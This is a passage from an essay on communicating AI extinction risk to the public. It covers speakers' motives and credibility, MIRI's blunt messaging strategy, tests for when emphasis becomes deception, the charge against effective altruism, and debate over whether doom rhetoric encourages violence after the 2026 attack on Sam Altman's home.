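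There is quite a lot of evidence that people in the AI industry who warn about its dangers are sincere. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could talk more freely about the dangers. VandeHei and Allen describe reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. People who were only performing for the public would have little reason to hold the same opinion at work.

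Warnings about AI are also older than the companies. I. J. Good wrote about an ultraintelligent machine in 1965, Yudkowsky was warning about the danger in the 2000s, and Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Ball's article mentions Bostrom's book, which makes it hard to accept the subtitle's claim that the industry "imposed" the story. It would be more accurate to say that companies spread an existing story. But the earlier speakers had their own interests. The Singularity Institute needed donations, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had a book to sell.

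Sacks made a better argument in September, when he said that companies worried about AI could slow down without Washington's permission (Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). One reply, in the employees' letter, is that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone. Amodei's reply is that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

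Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. That is a meaningful sacrifice in a close race, but a small one compared with the danger Amodei describes. Continuing to build is poor evidence for or against his sincerity, because someone who sincerely believes that reckless rivals will carry on regardless may keep building, and so will someone who only wants the money.

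Resigning is better evidence of sincerity, but it is unclear how much Coxon gave up. Tenbarge notes that he had reportedly worked at Anthropic for only a few weeks or months. His sincerity also doesn't show that he was right. When CNN asked him how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face incident, which was public knowledge. Ball asked what inside knowledge the warning was based on, and how Hubinger had arrived at his estimate of more than 10% within a decade. These are better questions than whether the two men were paid to say it, because a researcher can know how to train a model without having any special insight into whether it could wipe out humanity.

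### How much should a motive count?

Bayes' theorem gives a rough idea of how far to discount an interested speaker. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. She also thinks that a company that profits from warnings would have a 90% chance of issuing one if the danger were real, and a 60% chance if it weren't. When the company issues a warning, her estimate rises to only 14%:

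(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 14%

Now suppose that the warning comes from someone with nothing to gain, who would have only a 10% chance of giving it if there were no danger. Her estimate rises to 50%:

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.09 ÷ 0.18 = 50%

Self-interest weakens reassurances in the same way. If a company would have a 90% chance of calling AI safe when it was safe, and a 60% chance when it was dangerous, its assurance would lower her estimate of the probability that AI is dangerous from 10% to only about 7%. The same assurance from a speaker who would rarely call dangerous AI safe could lower it to about 1%.

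The disinterested speaker in this example is probably unrealistic, since honest people make mistakes and money isn't the only motive. Academics want attention, and campaigners want to have been right. A large number of speakers can also mislead. The 1,171 employees who signed the July letter work in one industry, talk to each other and have read many of the same arguments, so they aren't 1,171 independent witnesses.

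### Who profits from reassurance?

Investors and governments can gain from reassuring the public, just as companies can gain from warning it. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in technology startups, called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", arguing that AI is not alive and has no motives. But a chess program has no desires in the human sense either, and it still beats people who are trying to stop it. Andreessen also accused some supporters of regulation of wanting protection from competitors. He may be right about them, but his own firm would benefit if its startups faced fewer rules.

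Sacks told CBS News in September, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He is a venture capitalist who has spent much of his career on the kind of company he says regulation would hurt. He also advises an administration determined to stay ahead of China, and Serazio notes that AI spending is propping up the American economy. British ministers had a similar interest when they told the public that beef was safe.

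Curi's sources in Washington wanted AI leaders to persuade Americans of AI's benefits, and some thought the companies should build their products safely and say less. Their main complaint was that warnings were politically damaging. An executive who followed this advice would reassure the public without having learned anything new about the risk.

Companies also reassure people without mentioning danger, as in commercials that show AI helping with a eulogy. Ball is equally sceptical of Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, which he says dismays people who develop drugs. Even Amodei's warnings include some reassurance. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", which the head of an AI company needs to believe to stay in business.

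People can expect less than catastrophe for reasons other than self-interest. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

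Readers can test these claims, unlike the AAAI panel's vague assurance of "low likelihood" in 2009. The claims already have some support, since Benjamin Todd found that AI's effect on economic growth and employment has stayed small despite its rapid progress. The three researchers aren't advising complacency, as they also want institutional reform and more investment in society's ability to withstand shocks.

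Their argument is weaker against some dangers than others. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise itself around AI, which would slow both the benefits and many of the harms. An AI system that broke into computers wouldn't have to wait for anyone to adopt it. Much of their disagreement with Christiano is about whether a catastrophe would depend on institutions that change slowly, and we can't settle that by looking at either side's income.

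### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. It included no evidence, probability, date or policy proposal. Two months earlier, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. People who were worried about AI but opposed a pause had a good reason not to sign that letter. They had much less to object to in the one-sentence statement.

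Hinton, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the statement, and their names gave it most of its force. Readers unfamiliar with AI learned that people who understood it were worried. But three of the four ran AI companies, which invited the objection that the warning was a sales pitch. Other signatories had no such stake. They included the environmentalist Bill McKibben and Alan Robock, a climate scientist known for his work on nuclear winter, though neither was an expert on AI.

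In one American survey that year, 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The researchers then asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers, and sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. An answer could count towards several themes:

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
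| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep control of AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

The statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war to show how serious the risk was, but the comparison also encouraged people to rank the dangers. Many of those who disagreed said that nuclear war or pandemics were worse, or that the statement should have been about climate change, though they might still have supported action on AI. Younger people were more likely than older people to name other priorities (43% compared with 28%).

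Few people thought the idea sounded like science fiction, though Anders Sandberg and other Extropians had worried so much that it would. Suspicion of the signatories' motives wasn't among the main themes either. But many respondents may not have known who had signed, and 2023 was three years before the companies' share sales. People also can't always identify their real reasons, so someone who distrusts technology executives might say instead that climate change is more urgent.

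Some supporters of AI safety have worried that the public hears about extinction mainly from white men in technology and concludes that it isn't a concern for people like themselves. In the researchers' other surveys, women showed little sign of this. They were more likely than men to expect harm from AI and to support regulation and a pause.

### Experiments that change the speaker

There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that attributes the same extinction warning to a company head, a former employee and an outside academic. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run, but for now the best evidence comes from research on other topics.

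In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students articles on four topics, including whether it was possible to build an atomic submarine. Some students read that J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the submarine article, and others that the same article came from *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper. Across the four topics, about 23% of opinions, on net, moved towards the article's position when the source was trustworthy, compared with about 7% when it wasn't.

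A speaker who argues against his own interests can overcome a bad reputation. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed this in 1966 with a made-up newspaper interview in which a criminal or a prosecutor discussed how much power courts should have. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. This may help explain why a junior researcher who attacked his own employer got more attention than decades of warnings from philosophers. It also suggests that Sacks's accusation could do real damage, because an executive who seems to profit from regulation no longer appears to be arguing against his interests.

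People also notice whether speakers follow their own advice. Shahzeen Attari and two colleagues reported in 2016 that Americans found a climate researcher less credible if he used a lot of energy, and were less willing to save energy as a result. The heads of AI companies might have the same problem, since they warn about superintelligence while trying to build it, though someone who believes Amodei's account of the race with authoritarian states may not see this as hypocrisy.

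A trusted speaker's advantage may not last. When Hovland and Weiss questioned their students again four weeks later, agreement with the trustworthy sources had fallen and agreement with the untrustworthy ones had risen, so the gap had nearly disappeared. Later researchers found that a message from an unreliable source becomes more persuasive over time only under certain conditions, such as when people learn about the source after reading the message. Online, people often read a warning before they find out who wrote it.

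## How much of what they believe should communicators say?

Even readers who know who wrote a warning may not know whether the writer told them everything he thinks. People who fear extinction from AI have argued among themselves for years about how much to tell the public. Some want to tell everyone exactly how bad they think the situation is. Others would rather talk about harms the audience already worries about, or wait for a better moment. Some risk communication researchers think that people presenting evidence shouldn't try to persuade anyone.

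### The case for bluntness

In 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, made bluntness its official policy. It put communication and policy ahead of technical research and set out to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI said in its *2024 Communications Strategy* that several people had advised it to be more diplomatic and stay within the Overton window (the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without seeming extreme), but that it wanted to "shatter" the window instead.

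MIRI argued that many other groups were already being diplomatic, and that many of their staff agreed with it in private but gave the public a "watered-down version". It also thought that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them. Above all, it didn't believe a milder message could succeed, because it was asking for so much. It expected legislators to bargain AI bills down to weak compromises unless they understood that the technology would kill everyone, including their own children.

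Most organisations may be right to be diplomatic, but if forty are cautious and none is frank, a frank one may add more than another cautious one. This assumes that listeners can tell the organisations apart. The graduate student who criticised Yudkowsky in 2010 feared that they couldn't, and that one speaker who seemed ridiculous would put people off the whole subject.

MIRI admitted that it was hard to measure which methods worked and that it was very likely making some mistakes. It also kept some of its work private, writing in a recap of the year that this work required "discretion or timing". This is not hypocritical, because an organisation can keep a meeting with a senator private without misleading anyone about how dangerous it thinks AI is.

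In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) urged everyone who worried about AI to say so plainly. He argued that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who seems ashamed of fearing extinction teaches them to find the fear shameful. He described a dinner with an elected official at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and thought this could start within three years.

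Soares used "courage" to mean naming the main problem, which a speaker can do politely and while inviting disagreement. In the comments, he approved of telling people that AI is their most likely cause of death, if the speaker believes it. He disapproved of someone who fears superintelligence but mentions only terrorists with bioweapons, and of someone who thinks the danger is substantial but asks people to care "even if" the chance is very small. Paul Christiano's remark to his Toronto audience in November 2026 would have met this standard. So would Bilal Chughtai's statement, when he left Google DeepMind that September, that AI "has the potential to kill us all" (Wright, 2026, *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns*).

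One commenter, who disagreed with Soares about much else, agreed that people should state their beliefs without shame, but pointed out that the belief needn't be that everyone will die. Someone who thinks the threat is real and that society should do more about it can say just that. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, warned against treating a claim as obvious when the audience doubts it, because listeners will wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots. He tries to show which of his claims he expects people to find harder to accept. Soares replied that he wasn't asking anyone to pretend.

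A speaker can also be frank without endorsing MIRI's remedy. Another commenter, who reasoned from a risk of about 25%, said he couldn't honestly say AI development "should stop" without saying how, because many ways of stopping it might make things worse. He compared this to Iranian leftists campaigning to end the Shah's regime and then getting the one that replaced it. For someone with these views, the candid message is longer and harder to quote than MIRI's.

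### What the endorsements show

Soares's main evidence was the praise he and Yudkowsky had collected for their forthcoming book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. They had approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People with a very slight connection to the two men, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, also responded well.

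Soares acknowledged that few of the famous strangers they e-mailed replied, and that most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. He couldn't recall an approach through friends of friends that had failed, but thought there were probably a few. He had tried to record every attempt in a table, which "quickly devolved into chaos".

Even if the seven security professionals were picked at random, strong praise from five of them would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 92%. They weren't picked at random, and people seeking endorsements naturally start with those who might say yes. Elected officials, whose support would matter most for a treaty, mostly stayed silent in public even when they praised the book privately. An endorser may also believe less than the title claims. Some of the reactions Soares described amounted to saying that this was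 an important issue people should discuss, which someone can believe while doubting the book's conclusion.

There was also nothing to compare the results with, because nobody offered the same people a milder book. Bernanke might have liked one just as much. But the endorsements count against one fear, that respectable people will avoid anyone who talks bluntly about extinction. A friend of Soares who had argued for caution said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" his picture of what was acceptable in Washington.

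Reviews are a fairer test of the book than endorsements, because writers can't choose their reviewers. The book came out in September 2025 and became a *New York Times* bestseller, though Soares had asked readers to pre-order it to help get it onto such lists. *The Guardian*'s review was favourable. Stephen Marche, reviewing it for the *New York Times*, compared it to a Scientology manual, the kind of comparison Anders Sandberg had hoped in 1997 to spare transhumanists. A review on Lawfare, a national security site, called the prose persuasive but the central thesis unproven. Bluntness brought the book a wide audience, but far less agreement than the endorsements might suggest.

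### The quarrel over a California bill

Soares had a longer-running disagreement about SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. While his friends were drafting it, he advised them to say explicitly that AI might cause extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent that. They kept the bill modest. The legislature weakened it further before passing it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

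One of the drafters concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder one might have become law, but Soares concluded that the message had never got through. He pointed to Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who had criticised AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary young industry. He thought they had some excuse, because people who truly expected everyone to die wouldn't ask for annual reports, a mismatch he called "fishy".

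He admitted that both of them had read the veto as support for what they already believed. Shlegeris asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting a stronger one, and suggested that the companies lobbying against it certainly wouldn't have. Soares replied that he had probably expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but to do more for public debate. They were partly disagreeing about aims. A legislator trying to win one vote this year and a campaigner trying to change what people discuss over five years can both be right to choose different words.

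### Starting with jobs, or waiting

The opposite strategy is to lead with jobs or children and build support for rules that would also reduce the risk of extinction. Philip Trippenbach and his colleagues recommend it because Americans found those messages more compelling. This strategy also lets people cooperate without agreeing about everything. For example, a parent worried about chatbots and a researcher worried about superintelligence may both want independent audits.

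Soares thinks this strategy does more harm than its supporters realise. Talking about a lesser worry leaves less time for the main one, and officials who are starting to wonder about superintelligence may conclude that experts aren't concerned about it. The speaker may also antagonise people who share the larger fear but dislike regulation aimed at the lesser one. And when he warns next year that everyone may die, listeners will wonder why he didn't mention it before. These objections have less force when the speaker is worried about jobs as well as superintelligence, as plenty of people are.

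Others have urged caution about timing. In 2023, when AI extinction was suddenly in the news, one warning was that outreach might have been "too successful too soon". If the public demands action before anyone has worked out which rules would help, politicians may pass whatever proposals are ready, and bad rules can be hard to repeal.

Waiting makes more sense if opinion will shift on its own. Shlegeris thinks it largely did, because AI kept getting better and people in Washington could see it. Soares gives more credit to the people who had been making blunt arguments there for years, and says that congressional staff were already receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023. The two explanations are hard to separate, since the arguments and the better models came at the same time. But anyone who waited in 2023 because they assumed they had decades was relying on the sort of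 forecast that AI progress has since made less plausible. It's also hard for one group to wait effectively when dozens of others are free to speak.

### Informing without persuading

In 2020 Michael Blastland, David Spiegelhalter and three colleagues proposed a different aim in *Nature*. Their five rules, as listed in the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication's *Communicating the potential outcomes of policies*, are:

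- Inform, not persuade.
- Offer balance, not false balance.
- Disclose uncertainties.
- State the quality of the evidence.
- Inoculate against misinformation, which means warning people about misleading claims before they meet them.

*Be clear, be trustworthy* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2023) argues that communicators can't simply expect trust and have to be trustworthy. A message about AI that met this standard would say how widely experts' estimates of the risk of extinction differ, explain that these are judgements not based on past cases, and set out what a proposed law would cost as well as what it might prevent.

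False balance is much harder to avoid on this subject than on vaccines, where the evidence settles most of the important questions. Soares, who thinks most experts see a serious problem, complains that people in Washington take sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun to represent the scientific consensus. A sceptic could complain just as sincerely that newspapers give too much space to Yudkowsky, and both would see false balance in an article that gave each side equal space.

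The rule against persuading suits a government agency or a scientific academy, which serves people on every side. It can't apply to everyone, because a democracy also needs people who argue for particular laws. But a campaigner can openly try to persuade and still follow the other four rules. This may lose the campaigner some support in the short run, as openness about vaccines did, but it leaves readers better able to decide whether the campaigner is right.

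### When emphasis becomes deception

A speaker can mislead people without saying anything false. Consider a leaflet by a woman whose main fear is that AI will cause human extinction:

"AI could take your office job. Companies already use it for work that clerks and paralegals used to do. Ask your state senator to vote for the AI Accountability Bill, which would require independent safety tests before a company releases a powerful new model."

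The leaflet's author believes every sentence in it. She supports the bill because safety tests might catch a model that people couldn't control. So the leaflet satisfies the rule Yudkowsky followed in 2002, when he refused to spread attractive ideas that he thought were untrue.

One test is whether readers would feel misled if they learned the author's reasons. Suppose the leaflet prompts a paralegal to write to her senator, and she later reads an interview in which its author explains that the reason for supporting the bill is the risk of extinction. She might be annoyed that the leaflet didn't mention this. She would have a much stronger complaint that the bill won't protect her job, since a model can pass every safety test and still do her work for less money. The leaflet never says the bill would protect jobs, but it puts the threat and the bill next to each other so that readers will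 infer it. It fails the test mainly because of that false implication.

Now suppose the bill also pays for retraining and makes employers give a year's notice before replacing staff with AI. The paralegal gets what the leaflet seemed to offer, and the author's private motive matters much less to her. People don't usually feel cheated when they learn that a food bank volunteer has religious reasons for helping. Some readers would still object, perhaps because they think talk of extinction is nonsense and don't want to help anyone who spreads it. To get a sense of how many, the author could show the leaflet to twenty people like those she hopes to reach, then tell them her reasons and ask how they feel.

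Another test is whether the author would answer a direct question truthfully. If someone calls to ask whether the campaign is really about jobs, she can say that jobs matter to her but that she is more afraid of AI killing everyone. If she would say "yes, only jobs", she is prepared to lie. This test detects outright concealment, but it is easy to pass because hardly anyone who gets a leaflet calls the author. The test is harder for a spokesperson who faces questions every day.

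She could satisfy both tests more fully by fixing the bill and adding the line "We also campaign on the risk that AI could cause human extinction" at the bottom. This might lose her some signatures. If the leaflet stops working with the line included, its earlier success depended on readers not knowing about that campaign.

Neither test covers everything, because readers may not feel deceived even when an author leaves out the information he considers most important to their lives. How much this omission matters depends on the speaker's role. A doctor who suspects cancer must not discuss only the patient's weight, however good the advice, because the patient relies on the doctor for a full account. Nobody relies on a leaflet for that, but a scientist advising a legislature has a role much closer to the doctor's.

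The tests also apply to reassurance. Suppose an AI executive privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% but publishes a leaflet against regulation that mentions only new medicines. Patients who supported him would have good reason to feel misled.

### The charge against effective altruism

The most detailed accusation of this kind concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, argues that from the beginning the movement presented itself to the public and new recruits as a campaign against global poverty, while its core members cared most about AI and existential risk. Gleiberman observed the movement's online forums for four years without taking part, and drew on 4,836 documents.

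According to Gleiberman, the same words meant different things to newcomers and core members. Newcomers heard that "impartiality" meant caring as much about a child in Africa as about one nearby, while to core members it mainly meant caring as much about people who might live millions of years from now. This shared vocabulary formed a "credibility bridge" that led recruits in small steps from malaria nets to superintelligence. The most damaging quotation comes from Jonas Vollmer, who explained in 2018 that the fundraising group he had helped run prioritised the long-term future, but "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* later made the charge more bluntly.

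Defenders reply that the ambiguity is part of the idea. Two people who agree to do as much good as possible may choose malaria nets or AI safety, depending on whether they think anyone can influence the distant future. The AI work was not secret, either. Gleiberman reports that 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, had put AI and existential risk at the top of its published list of problems since 2016, and describes the agenda as "hidden in plain sight". The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder, says he spent years on poverty before the arguments about future generations won him over. If many members changed their minds in the same way, the movement would look much as Gleiberman describes without anyone having planned it.

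The philosopher Sebo (2024) accepts part of the charge and hypothesizes that effective altruism is "partly esoteric". People who want to do the most good often have to focus on nearer goals in everyday life, and this can sometimes require deception, including self-deception. He thinks many projects are like this and doesn't find it especially troubling, but he leaves open whether the movement is also esoteric in worse ways.

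Gleiberman shows that some leaders noticed poverty attracted people more easily, and welcomed it when recruits moved on to other causes. As early as 2012, MacAskill wrote approvingly of newcomers who started with poverty or animals and were often convinced about existential risk later. But Gleiberman didn't interview recruits, so the study doesn't show how many misunderstood the movement or minded when they found out. Someone who gave money for malaria nets has little to complain about if the money bought nets. A student who spent two years organising a campus group against poverty, and then found that its leaders mostly wanted AI researchers, has more reason to complain. The movement does quite well on the direct question, since its leaders said publicly that people misunderstood it, although they had also written some of the popular books that gave people the wrong idea.

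### Despair

A candid message can hurt the people who believe it. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post announcing a new MIRI strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity wasn't going to work out how to keep superintelligent AI safe, so people should help it to die with slightly more dignity. Because of the date, readers could hope the post was a joke. Yudkowsky raised that possibility in the post but left them to decide.

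He defined dignity as the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability of survival. Each doubling of the odds adds one bit, so raising the chance from 1% to 2% adds about one bit, as does raising it from one in a million to two in a million. Dignity could substitute for efficacy as a reason to keep working, because an action could count as worthwhile even if no one believed it would save the world.

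Some readers found this steadying and others found it crushing. In one well-known comment, a reader rejected the attitude with an obscenity and invited people to get to work. A few days later Jeffrey Ladish, who also worried about AI, suggested "playing to your outs", a phrase from card games meaning that a player who can win only by drawing one particular card should play as if it will come. Ladish and Yudkowsky would have recommended much the same work, but Ladish thought many people would do it better if they were trying to win.

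Comments are a poor measure of the harm, because people who gave up or stopped reading are the least likely to have left one. Research on fear appeals gives better reason for concern, since the post combined an extreme threat with almost no remedy. Three years later, a newcomer commenting on Soares's essay described the "blood chilling dread" of reading headlines about AI.

Although this isn't a good enough reason to hide the danger from adults, who may want to know about it whether or not they can do anything, it is a reason to consider who is listening. A congressional staff member has colleagues and can draft a bill, but a frightened 15-year-old watching a video alone may have no company and nothing they can do. Speakers can also tell people about actions that might help, provided they believe in them. Yudkowsky's message changed in this respect. By 2026 he was campaigning for an international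 treaty, and he wrote that he felt "a little humbled" when politicians seemed to amend a proposal after talking to him.

### Does talk of doom encourage violence?

On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan. Prosecutors also accuse him of threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

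The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt blamed people such as Yudkowsky, telling Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers even if it never calls for violence. She also pointed to November 2025, when OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI was threatening to murder people at the company's offices.

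In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026), Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues that people who expect the end of the world accept greater risks and may decide that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. The Islamic State and some white supremacists have used apocalyptic ideas to justify killing.

But Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans believed they were living in the end times. That is around 100 million adults, almost all of them peaceful, so knowing that someone expects an apocalypse barely helps predict whether they are dangerous. Such beliefs could still slightly raise the overall risk of violence. If a warning reached 50 million people and drove one in ten million to violence, it would lead to five attacks, and no experiment with a few thousand participants could detect the effect. In April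 2026 there was no clear trend of AI-related violence, according to Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026), and some of the anger had little to do with extinction. A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the house of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, replied that a belief doesn't become false because somebody might use it to justify violence. That is correct, but Weiss-Blatt and Abrams were objecting to how people talk, and people can reasonably consider consequences when deciding what to say. He answers them better when he argues that violence would not prevent extinction, because companies would replace any researcher or executive who disappeared, and data centres elsewhere would keep running. He concludes that only a law that applied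 in every country could work. This argument gives a frightened but clear-headed listener a strong reason to reject violence, though it may not persuade someone who is severely ill.

His experience also shows how plain speech can go wrong. In *TIME* in 2023 he wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce a treaty. He mentioned airstrikes because he thought states needed to know in advance what the treaty would mean. Critics turned this into a call for "bombing datacenters", which he says removed the difference between a government enforcing the law and a man with a truck bomb. The critics were wrong to invent a quotation, but a writer who mentions an airstrike in a short magazine article can expect many people to hear about that and not about the treaty.

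Altman responded to the attack by asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recalled that in 2015 he had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. It asked what de-escalating would mean if that was true. Abrams's advice to rely on "facts and not fear" is sensible but raises the same difficulty, because someone who believes that AI will probably kill everyone regards this as a fact and will find it frightening however calmly he puts it. *You can't trust violence*, an essay by a campaigner against AI risk, says it is a double standard to blame people who warn of a danger for what others do about it.

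Some people who issue warnings accept more responsibility than that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, expects it to become harder to convey how dire the situation is without encouraging violence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted the view that the AI safety community isn't to blame. On this view, people can still misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, so preventing radicalisation has to be "an active, ongoing effort".

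Dismissing people's fears could be dangerous too. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns. Platformer argued that people who believe they can control AI companies through votes and laws are less likely to attack them, and criticised OpenAI for fighting those laws.

Protest groups say they offer a peaceful outlet. The suspect had posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to dangerous AI development. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one that seemed ambiguous, according to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). He had also joined Stop AI's forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When the group said yes, he stopped posting. If he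 is guilty, neither group's rules were enough to stop him, though nobody can count the people such groups may have calmed. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the attack made its work more important, because people needed "something other than violence to do".
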